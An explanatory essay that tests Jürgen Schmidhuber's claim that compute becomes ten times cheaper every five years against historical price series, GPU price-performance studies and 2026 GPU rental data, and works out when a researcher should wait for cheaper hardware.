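# Falling Compute Prices and the Timing of AI Research

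## The claim that compute gets ten times cheaper every five years

Computing has been getting cheaper for about eighty years, and artificial intelligence has gained more from this than most fields because its dominant method, training neural networks, takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. Researchers published many of the ideas behind this method decades ago, but they got small results on the machines of the day, and the field often lost interest. The ideas succeeded much later, on much faster machines. How much of the delay was due to hardware is debatable, but it matters to anyone choosing a research problem now, because an experiment that is too expensive this year may be affordable well before the end of their career.

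Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, says that compute gets ten times cheaper every five years. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, or its capacity to perform it. Schmidhuber is scientific director of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, and his group developed the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. He has a stake in the claim because his group's work depended on faster computers. In a 2017 Deutsche Telekom interview, *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that the group began this work in the 1990s and had to wait for computers 10,000 or 100,000 times faster before it could show the value of its algorithms.

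### FLOP, GPUs and Moore's law

Neural networks compute with numbers that have a fractional part, such as 0.37 or −12.5. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it does each second, written FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion a second, can do about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP in a day. Real programs reach only part of this peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

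A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires running the same calculation for millions of pixels at once. Developers now train most neural networks on them.

Price-performance means computing speed per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. A 2,000 dollar chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s gives 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If its successor runs twice as fast and costs twice as much, price-performance is unchanged.

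Moore's law describes the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip, not the price of compute, though people often use the name for other improvements in computers. The number doubles every 18 months in Schmidhuber's version and every two years in the more common one. More transistors don't necessarily make compute cheaper, because a chip with twice as many can cost more than twice as much, or its designers can use the extra transistors for memory instead of arithmetic. The two trends are easy to confuse because a tenfold gain in five years is also a doubling every 18 months. But the price trend began before chips existed. Schmidhuber starts it with a machine made of relays, and the first integrated circuits date from 1958 and 1959.

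### What training a network costs

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, goes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer gives an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat.

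Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function turns the gap between the output and the right answer into a single number, L, and the goal is to make L small. Gradient descent does so in many small steps. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how much L would rise if w rose slightly, and then moves w a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

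Here η is the step size. Backpropagation computes the slopes efficiently. It starts at the output and works backwards using the chain rule, reusing the results from each layer to calculate the slopes for the layer before it, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. The crude alternative is to nudge each weight separately and rerun the whole network each time, which takes a million runs for a million weights.

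A layer that links 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs about two million FLOP per example, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about four million more, for a total of six million. Ten passes over a million examples then take 6 × 10^13 FLOP, which is the network's training compute. The 10^14 FLOP/s machine above could in principle do this in under a second, while a machine doing one operation per second would take about two million years.

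### Schmidhuber's wording

Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, starts from the Z3, the first working programmable general-purpose computer, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed in 1941. It performed roughly one elementary operation, such as an addition, per second. "Since then, every 5 years, compute got 10 times cheaper", Schmidhuber writes. He adds that by 2021, eighty years later, the same money, adjusted for inflation, bought a machine that could execute about 10 million billion instructions per second. His December 2025 revision, titled *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, leaves the passage almost unchanged and still uses 2021 as the end date.

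That 2021 figure carries less weight as evidence than it seems to, because it is the five-year claim multiplied out over eighty years. Sixteen five-year periods of tenfold gains make 10^16, or 10 million billion. Schmidhuber gives no price for the Z3 in the passage and does not name the modern machine. Two other figures of his are also the claim multiplied out. In a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that computing had become about a million billion times cheaper in 75 years, and his rate gives 10^15 over that period. The show notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), a podcast interview, put compute in the early 1990s at ten million times its present price, and his rate gives 10^7 over 35 years.

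His figures are less consistent when he speaks without calculating them from his rule. Malinga (2022), in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*, quotes him at a conference in Riyadh saying that computers do almost a billion billion operations per second for a fraction of the old price. That is around 10^18, about sixty times what his rule gives for 2022. This mismatch doesn't make the rate wrong. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* independently finds that computing per dollar has grown about ten times every five years since 1940 in one long data set.

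Schmidhuber has also changed his estimate of the speed. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he wrote that hardware in the 1990s and 2000s was "getting roughly 1000 times faster per Euro per decade". *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, also reported a thousandfold gain over the preceding decade. Schmidhuber extended the rate to 2031, predicted that computers would be at least a million times faster by then, and called the prediction trivial. At his present rate of a hundredfold per decade, the gain from 2006 to 2031 would be a factor of 100,000. By his own later estimate, then, his forecast was at least ten times too high, because he had taken a fast decade as normal.

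Schmidhuber's extrapolations go well beyond 2031. In a 2017 interview with BCG, the consulting firm, he said that the human cortex had 100,000 times more connections than the artificial networks of the day, so networks of its size should be available for the same price by 2041, five tenfold gains later. In the *Annotated History* he extends the trend, "naively" as he admits, to cheap computers this century with a thousand times the raw power of all human brains together. His Scientific American essay puts ten billion brains at no more than 10^30 operations per second. A thousand times that is 10^33, which the rule reaches in 2106, 165 years after the Z3 and slightly too late for this century. Because 10^30 is an upper bound, a low enough estimate for the brain would put the date in this century. He also extends the trend to a physical limit that Hans Bremermann worked out in 1982, at most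 10^51 operations per second for a kilogram of matter in a litre of space. Fifty-one tenfold gains take 255 years, hence Schmidhuber's "circa 2200". He expects the trend to break within a few centuries because the solar system has a limited amount of mass to compute with.

### Converting the rate

Let the tenfold time T be the number of years it takes for a dollar to buy ten times as much compute. After t years, a dollar buys 10^(t/T) times as much. The doubling time is T × log10(2), or about 0.3T. If T = 5, the doubling time is about 1.5 years, and compute per dollar grows by about 58% a year, since 10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58.

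At this rate, a dollar buys about 16 times as much compute at the end of a six-year doctorate as at the start. Over a forty-year career, the compute a dollar buys grows 100 million-fold, so a 1,000 dollar machine bought at the end would have as much compute as 100 billion dollars bought at the start.

The same reasoning gives a formula for when an experiment becomes affordable. Suppose it costs C dollars today and the researcher has B dollars. After t years the cost has fallen to C × 10^(−t/T). Set that equal to B and solve for t:

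years to wait = T × log10(C / B)

If an experiment costs 1 million dollars and the budget is 1,000 dollars, the price has to fall by a factor of 1,000. That is three tenfold drops, which take 15 years at five years each.

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, a larger budget shortens it less than people tend to expect. Doubling the budget shortens the wait by one doubling time, or 1.5 years, and a tenfold larger budget of 10,000 dollars still leaves a wait of ten years. These figures also assume that the budget keeps pace with inflation. With 3% inflation and a grant fixed at 1,000 dollars in cash, the 15-year wait becomes 16 years.

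The answer depends most on T, the time compute takes to become ten times cheaper. Estimates run from 4 to 12 years, according to AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and the two ends lead to very different careers. The table compares the slow end with Schmidhuber's present rate and his 2007 rate.

| Tenfold time | Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain over 6 years | Gain over 40 years | Wait for a 1,000-fold fall in cost |
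|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years (Schmidhuber's 2007 rate) | 1 year | 100% | 63 times | 1 trillion times | 10 years |
| 5 years (his present claim) | 1.5 years | 58% | 16 times | 100 million times | 15 years |
| 12 years (slow end of the range) | 3.6 years | 21% | 3 times | 2,200 times | 36 years |

In the bottom row, the million-dollar experiment becomes affordable only around the time the researcher retires. An error in T that matters little over a doctorate puts the predicted price off by a factor of tens of thousands over a working life. The formula also assumes that the experiment stays the same and that the researcher does nothing but wait, and it does not settle whether waiting is wise.

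### Price, budget, laboratory spending and algorithms

Arguments about cheap compute go wrong most often because people slide between four quantities that move at different speeds.

The claim is about the market price of compute, which is roughly the same for everybody who buys the same hardware.

A researcher's budget, meaning the dollars they can spend on compute, may stay flat for decades while the compute it buys grows enormously. A flat budget is the sensible assumption for most people outside large companies.

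Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the training compute of machine-learning systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, not far from the price trend. From the early 2010s it doubled about every six months, which multiplies it by roughly a thousand in five years. At the claimed rate, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of ten, so the remaining factor of a hundred has to come mostly from laboratories buying more chips and running them for longer. Over such a five-year period, a researcher on a flat budget therefore gained ten times more compute but fell a hundred times further behind the frontier models, the most capable systems of the time. The tenfold gain helps someone repeat a known experiment, but anyone hoping to compete with the largest laboratories has to worry about the hundredfold loss.

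Schmidhuber himself conflates price and spending when he discusses the AI boom. In July 2026 he said on the Big Technology Podcast that his rate is "still true", and that whoever invests 1,000 billion dollars in GPUs today will lose 900 billion within five years, according to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). The rate implies only that the same computing capacity would cost 100 billion dollars to buy new in 2031. The old chips would still do the same arithmetic as when they were bought, and their owners would have had five years to earn money from them. The 900 billion would be a loss only if the owners also failed to earn it back. Schmidhuber does say that nobody has a business model to recover the money, but that is a judgement about business, which falling hardware prices cannot establish.

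Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given result, whatever hardware it runs on. A 2020 analysis by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that since 2012 the compute needed to reach the same performance on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, had halved every 16 months, according to the *‘experience curve’ directory*, an online bibliography. That is slightly faster than the claimed fall in hardware prices, and the two gains multiply. If price halves every 18 months and the required compute every 16, the cost of a fixed result halves about every eight and a half months and falls tenfold in about 2.3 years. The million-dollar result would then fit the 1,000 dollar budget after seven years instead of 15. Published methods are free to copy, so poor researchers benefit as readily as rich ones. But the 16-month figure comes from one benchmark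 that a great many people were working on, and an idea that nobody is working on doesn't get these gains.

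## What the price records show, 1941 to 2026

Estimates of how long compute takes to become ten times cheaper range from about four to sixteen years, mostly because researchers counted different things as compute and used prices from different sources. Price records for ordinary processors going back to the 1940s give a figure close to Schmidhuber's five years, while most GPU records give a longer one.

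### Processors since the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus published one of the longest price series in 2001. He took machines from the previous century and a half and converted the speed of each into standard operations per second, where a standard operation is a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. He then compared speed with price, corrected for consumer inflation. AI Impacts, whose review covers four such series, reports that he found average growth in speed per dollar of 55% a year since 1940, or a tenfold increase about every 5.3 years.

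The average combines decades with very different growth rates. Nordhaus found that compute per dollar grew less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote. Over twenty years, a dollar comes to buy 190 times as much compute at 30% growth and about 127,000 times as much at 80%. Schmidhuber's rule predicts a factor of 10,000 over twenty years, which would have been far too high for a researcher who started in 1960 and too low for one who started in 1980.

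Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) extended an older data set to 2014 and measured millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar. An instruction is a basic step a processor carries out, such as adding two whole numbers or moving a value in memory. In their data, MIPS per dollar rose by 14.2 powers of ten in 74 years, or tenfold every 5.2 years. Over the 80 years that Schmidhuber counts, this rate gives a gain of about 2 × 10^15, which is less than one power of ten below his 10^16.

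The two series agree partly because both draw on a list of machines that the roboticist Hans Moravec compiled. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different list, by John McCallum, though AI Impacts suspects that it rests on similar sources. Sandberg and Bostrom found that instructions per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, but FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years. Schmidhuber refers to elementary operations and instructions, and the record supports him quite well on that measure. Neural networks need FLOP, though, and at 7.7 years the gain over 80 years is about 2.5 × 10^10, some 400,000 times less than he claims.

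Schmidhuber's starting date also helps his case, because the steep fall in prices began at about the time of the Z3 and his eighty years leave out the slow period before it. For the half-century before 1940, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data imply that computing per dollar took about 20 years to grow tenfold, while Nordhaus found that it declined.

AI Impacts found that the fall in prices slowed between about 2011 and 2017, when the cheapest hardware was on track to become ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years, as measured by peak FLOP/s. At those rates, compute would become 300 to 10,000 times cheaper over a forty-year career. In the same review, AI Impacts estimates that prices fell tenfold roughly every four years over the last quarter-century, but one of the series behind that figure is a Wikipedia table that it calls dubious. Its staff spent half an hour trying to confirm the table's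 2015 entry and failed.

### Graphics processors since 2006

GPU records are more relevant to anyone training neural networks today. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, merged two existing lists and kept 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's peak FLOP/s by its price and fitted an exponential trend, in which this ratio grew tenfold every 8.17 years. The 95% confidence interval was 7.45 to 9.04 years, so five years is well outside that interval.

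Researchers had used 26 of those GPUs to train well-known machine-learning systems. These GPUs had a tenfold time of 6.86 years, with a wide interval of 5.1 to 10.4 because there were so few of them. Epoch AI doubts that the hardware itself improved faster here. Laboratories may have moved from middling GPUs to the best ones, which would make the GPUs in their papers appear to improve faster than GPUs in general. For the top GPUs of each month, 57 in all, progress was slower still, at 9.81 years. A 2018 GPU study by the Median Group had matched Schmidhuber's five years exactly, but Epoch AI found problems in its estimates, which the group has since corrected.

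Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only data-centre GPUs, the class of chip that dominates AI work, using 102 Nvidia models from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose 62.3% a year, but launch prices also rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, or tenfold every 6.7 years. On 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, or tenfold every 8.5 years. The price data are shaky because Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and the team had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis.

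The most recent figures come closest to Schmidhuber's claim. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how many of each AI chip companies bought in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, and divided the chips' total performance by total spending in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which includes Schmidhuber's 58%.

Three years is a short record, though, and nearly all the growth came in the second half. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation. The fitted rate also depends on the method. Between the first quarter and the last, the average rose by a factor of about 2.5, which is closer to 40% a year. Over forty years, growth at the low end of Epoch AI's interval would multiply performance per dollar by 220,000, and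 growth at the high end would multiply it by 640 million.

Older chips hardly became cheaper during this period. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the previous generation, at 30,000 dollars in 2023 and 26,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the gain in performance per dollar came from new designs. A longer comparison in the same analysis fits Schmidhuber's claim better. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. That is a tenfold improvement every 5.7 years.

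### Why the rates differ

Number precision accounts for much of the disagreement. A computer can store a number in 32 bits (FP32) or in 16 (FP16). The shorter format is faster and takes half the memory, but it is less exact, a loss that neural networks tolerate well. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times as fast.

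This jump appears in a series that tracks 16-bit speed across those years, but not in one that tracks ordinary 32-bit speed. A 2019 study by Bergal, cited by Epoch AI, found that compute prices took 14.7 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit numbers, 10 years for 16-bit numbers, and 6.1 years for 16-bit numbers with a combined multiply-and-add step. The study used very few data points, but the direction agrees with the Nvidia results.

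Chip designers can't keep shortening numbers forever, so some of this progress will not repeat. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tried to exclude gains that come only from shorter numbers by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

The sources' price measures differ as much as their speed measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, while Epoch AI's 2026 figures use inflation-adjusted estimates of what buyers paid. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's rate falls from 49% to 45%, so adjusting the Nvidia series would probably raise its rate by a few percentage points. An unweighted list of GPUs also counts a chip that nobody bought as heavily as one that sold in millions, whereas Epoch AI's 2026 average weights chips by how much buyers spent on them.

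Chipmakers' margins complicate that average. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes a large margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives only 2.3 times as much. But an outside researcher who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which Epoch AI leaves out.

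All the GPU series use peak speed, which Nvidia quotes at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly. Counting a feature that skips zeros raises the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar from 40.8% to 49.7% a year, but the feature helps only when at least half of the numbers are zero and the zeros follow a particular pattern.

The biggest gap between peak and achieved speed may come from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a GPU can fetch numbers) per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 31 years. Over a forty-year career, a program limited by memory bandwidth would become only about 20 times faster per dollar, while peak speed per dollar would rise by a factor of several hundred thousand.

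The table converts each rate into the gain over forty years.

| Source | Measure, per dollar | Years | Tenfold time | Gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's claim | Elementary operations | 1941–2021 | 5 years | 100 million times |
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 1940–2001 | 5.3 years | 41 million times |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions | 1940–2014 | 5.2 years | 47 million times |
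| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 1940s–2008 | 7.7 years | 160,000 times |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2006–2021 | 8.17 years | 80,000 times |
| Epoch AI, 26 GPUs used in machine learning | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2006–2021 | 6.86 years | 680,000 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 2007–2025 | 6.7 years | 880,000 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2007–2025 | 8.5 years | 54,000 times |
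| Epoch AI, chips sold | Peak bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 5.8 years | 8.5 million times |

Even a 54,000-fold gain is enormous, and a researcher planning a career could reasonably count on something of that size if the trend holds. But the price of the million-dollar experiment would take 15 years to fall to 1,000 dollars under Schmidhuber's rule, 17 years at the rate of the chips sold since 2023, and about 25 years at the rate of the 470 GPUs.

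### Renting the same GPU

Many researchers rent GPUs by the hour, so rental prices matter as well as purchase prices. Rents also allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the chip stays the same and only its price can change. The chips covered here are Nvidia's A100 (2020), H100 (2022), H200 (2024), B200 (2024) and B300 (2025). The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, and the GB300 combines B300-type chips with an Nvidia processor.

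SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows what they charged or paid to rent an H100 on a one-year contract. The middle half of prices ran from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and from $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025. The midpoint of that range fell 44% in about two and a half years, a rate at which a tenfold fall would take nearly ten years. Under Schmidhuber's rule, it would have fallen below a dollar. The H100's price was therefore already falling more slowly than the rule predicts before it began to rise.

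SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year H100 price rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected rents to drop sharply as the better Blackwell chips arrived.

SemiAnalysis blames a surge in demand during a supply shortage. Use of AI agents, which call a model many times during long tasks, grew quickly, as did image and video generation. Newly funded AI companies also wanted GPUs. Meanwhile, the price of memory chips soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres. Large AI laboratories renewed their leases on old H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due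 to open before August or September.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in a dramatic market, but other trackers also show a rise in 2026. Their figures differ on how large the rise was and when it started.

Ornn, which publishes an index of GPU rents, offers the widest set of comparisons. Its figures reached the press through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents in October were 160% above their January level for the H200, 120% above for the B200 and 35% above for the H100. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), adds that rents for most of the GPUs fell in the first quarter, with the H100 and B200 at one point about 23% below January, and began to recover in April and May. SemiAnalysis, by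 contrast, found that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose sharply in the first quarter.

Silicon Data, another index maker, found a smaller rise for the B200. The chip's spot rent (the price without a long contract) was 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item of 4 December. Rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and those on 24-month contracts rose 14%. H100 and A100 rents rose less. Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks over 200 data-centre companies, put the B300's rent at $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story.

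| GPU | Index | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 (+38%) |
| H100 | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| H200 | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| B200 | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| B200 | Silicon Data spot rent, in 钛媒体 | May to November 2026 | +28% |
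| B300 | Liquid Compute, in The Business Times | Late 2025 to end of October 2026 | $4.55 to $7.72 (+70%) |
| A100 | Ornn, in Asianet Newsable | January to October 2026 | Up, by an uncertain amount |

The A100 figure is uncertain because the two accounts of a16z's post conflict. The Russian report gives a rise of 9% since January. Asianet Newsable gives 9% as the low end of a different range, which measures how far rents exceeded what ordinary depreciation would predict. The Russian report probably mixed up the two measures.

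Some of the disagreement comes from how people rent GPUs. Most of the money goes into private contracts of six months or more, and the parties seldom publish the terms. The hourly prices that cloud companies advertise can stay fixed for months, even when there is nothing left to rent. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines advertised prices with surveys, stood at $2.82 for the H100 in January and $2.80 in March, while its one-year contract prices rose steeply. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction price of $2.74, from an index of smaller GPU clouds, with a median advertised price of $3.53, which was 29% higher.

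S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for oil and gas, has launched daily assessments of US rental prices for H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs, along with a weekly report starting 4 December.

### November and December 2026

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial report of 6 December. This was the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts SemiAnalysis tracks. On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 in late November.

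New supply explains much of the fall. For most of 2026, laboratories and large cloud companies held almost all new chips under contracts of up to five years, so few were rented on shorter terms and the prices were distorted. Nvidia is now helping smaller cloud companies bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity into use, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building three gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out. New American export rules have also left about 300 megawatts of capacity abroad without its intended customers. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres that had planned to serve Chinese companies were trying to sell the surplus to American buyers.

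SpaceX cut its own prices in the same month. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the company lowered its rate for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX was also seeking tenants for about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027, below the $6.53 that Ornn reported for current transactions.

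Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to the SemiAnalysis figures that there are now two markets. He said rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between the chips, and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs that don't need such connections. Musk both rents GPUs out and wants to rent more, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, small customers will see lower rents first.

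Prices hadn't fallen everywhere. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 for the week to 28 November. Its B300 price was about 50% above Liquid Compute's. In India, Karan Kirpalani of the cloud provider Neysa said in December that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced price increases of 50 to 70%, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

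### Rents, scarcity and the price of new chips

When the rent on an unchanged chip rises, more people want working GPUs than the market can supply at the old price. The increase doesn't measure how fast new chips are improving. If a new GPU does three times the work of an old one and sells for twice the price, its price-performance is 50% better, whatever happens to rents. But if every new GPU already has a customer, anyone who needs compute this month has to bid for the old ones, which raises their rent. Rents on old chips fall reliably only when new ones are plentiful enough to compete with them.

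The shortage may have raised purchase prices too. Server makers raised their prices in early 2026, and Epoch AI's series wouldn't fully capture this because it covers only the chip and stops at the end of 2025. The rate of 49% a year may therefore not have continued through 2026. The rental indexes can't settle this question, which requires purchase prices for 2026 and the speeds of the chips that companies bought.

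GPU rents are also a poor guide to the cost of getting a fixed result. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, observed that these rents and the price of AI tokens had moved in opposite directions during the year. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. Kirpalani says that token prices have fallen sharply even as rents rose. Better chips and software produce more tokens per hour of GPU time, and sellers may also be accepting thinner margins.

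Schmidhuber predicts that 1,000 billion dollars' worth of GPUs will lose 900 billion of their value within five years. If rents fell at the same rate, the rent on any given chip would drop by 37% a year. The six-year-old A100's rent should then have fallen by about 30% between January and mid-October 2026, but during the shortage it rose. The H100's one-year rent should have fallen to a quarter of its early 2023 level after three years, but in April 2026 it was still nearly 80% of that level.

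In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributed this resilience to models that anyone can download and run, arguing that they give older GPUs useful work long after newer ones appear. Ornn sells GPU price data and so gains from interest in this market, but the A100's rent is consistent with the argument.

Schmidhuber's figure is less extreme in accounting terms than it sounds. Companies commonly write off a GPU in equal steps over six years, which leaves a sixth of the purchase price on the books after five. On a 500 billion dollar purchase that is 83 billion, not far from his 50 billion. The cost of replacing the same compute would fall to about 68 billion if compute per dollar grew at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, and to 122 billion at the slower rate across its set of 470 GPUs. A data centre would hold its value somewhat better, since part of the money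 goes into buildings, cooling and power lines.

These sums leave out rental income, and in 2026 even A100 owners could charge higher rents than at the start of the year. People who buy in 2026 are in a weaker position because they are paying shortage prices, and new capacity in 2027 could bring rents down before they earn their money back.

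## Start now, wait, or buy an expensive machine early

A researcher who expects compute to get cheaper can wait for a better machine, work now on methods that will improve as compute grows, or pay a high price today for a machine that will be ordinary in ten years. The earlier formula for the wait, T × log10(C / B), covers experiments the researcher can't afford at all. Waiting can also make sense when the researcher can afford only a machine that would take years to finish the job.

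### Waiting for a faster machine

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), by five astronomers at the University of Arizona, works out when this happens. The paper jokingly calls the delay "slacking", but its mathematics is sound. It assumes that the compute a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months, which is almost exactly Schmidhuber's rate.

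Suppose a job would take N months on today's machine. After s months of waiting, the same money buys a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job then takes N × 2^(−s/18) months. Counted from today, it ends at

finish = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting pushes the start back by a month and makes the run shorter. For a long job, the run at first shrinks by more than a month for every month of delay, so waiting helps. The benefit fades as the run gets shorter, and the best time to start is when one more month of waiting takes exactly one month off the run. Calculus gives the rate at which the run shrinks, and setting it to one gives

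N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 1

Now write tc for 18 / ln 2, which is about 26 months. The equation becomes 2^(s/18) = N / tc, and taking logarithms gives

best wait = tc × ln(N / tc)

With this wait, the run takes tc months whatever the size of the job. Including the wait, the job ends after tc × (1 + ln(N / tc)) months. If N, the time the job would take today, is less than tc (26 months), the best wait is negative, so the researcher should start at once.

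A job that would take ten years if started today has N = 120 months. The best wait is 26 × ln(120 / 26), or about 40 months. The run then takes 26 months and ends at about month 66, four and a half years earlier than if it had started today.

The threshold tc depends on how fast prices fall and equals d / ln 2, where d is the doubling time. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, which makes tc about 43 months. At that rate, the ten-year job is best started after about 44 months, and it ends near month 87. The table gives the best plan for jobs of other lengths.

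| Job on today's machine | Best wait, 18-month doubling | Finish | Best wait, 2.46-year doubling | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | Month 24 | None | Month 24 |
| 5 years | 22 months | Month 48 | 15 months | Month 57 |
| 10 years | 40 months | Month 66 | 44 months | Month 87 |
| 20 years | 58 months | Month 84 | 74 months | Month 116 |

Waiting saves little time on jobs near the threshold. For a five-year job at the slower rate, it saves less than three months. Gottbrath and colleagues write that waiting ten months gets a 40-month job done five months sooner, but their formula gives just under three.

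Moderately misjudging how fast compute prices fall does little harm. A researcher who trusts the 18-month figure and waits 40 months, when the true doubling time is 2.46 years, still finishes the ten-year job at month 87. Expecting prices to fall when they don't is much worse. If prices stay flat, the same wait delays the finish from month 120 to month 160. If prices rise, each month of delay also lengthens the run, so waiting doesn't help a job of any size. Renters faced rising prices during the 2026 shortage, when the number of H100 hours a fixed sum could buy fell 28% within five months.

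The calculation also assumes that the researcher buys one machine and keeps it to the end. Someone who rents can move the job to better chips along the way. If rents fell as fast as purchase prices, and the renter started now and spent the same amount every month, the work done by month t would be tc × (2^(t/18) − 1). The job is finished when this equals N, at tc × ln(1 + N / tc), or month 45 for the ten-year job. The renter pays for all 45 months, so this may not be the cheapest plan, but it finishes 21 months sooner than waiting to buy.

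As with the earlier formula, doubling the budget saves only one doubling time, provided the job can run on two machines at once and stays above the threshold. A rival with ten times the money can start the ten-year job today and finish it in a year. The researcher who waited finishes more than four years later, which matters if only the first result counts. A grant that expires before month 40 rules out waiting.

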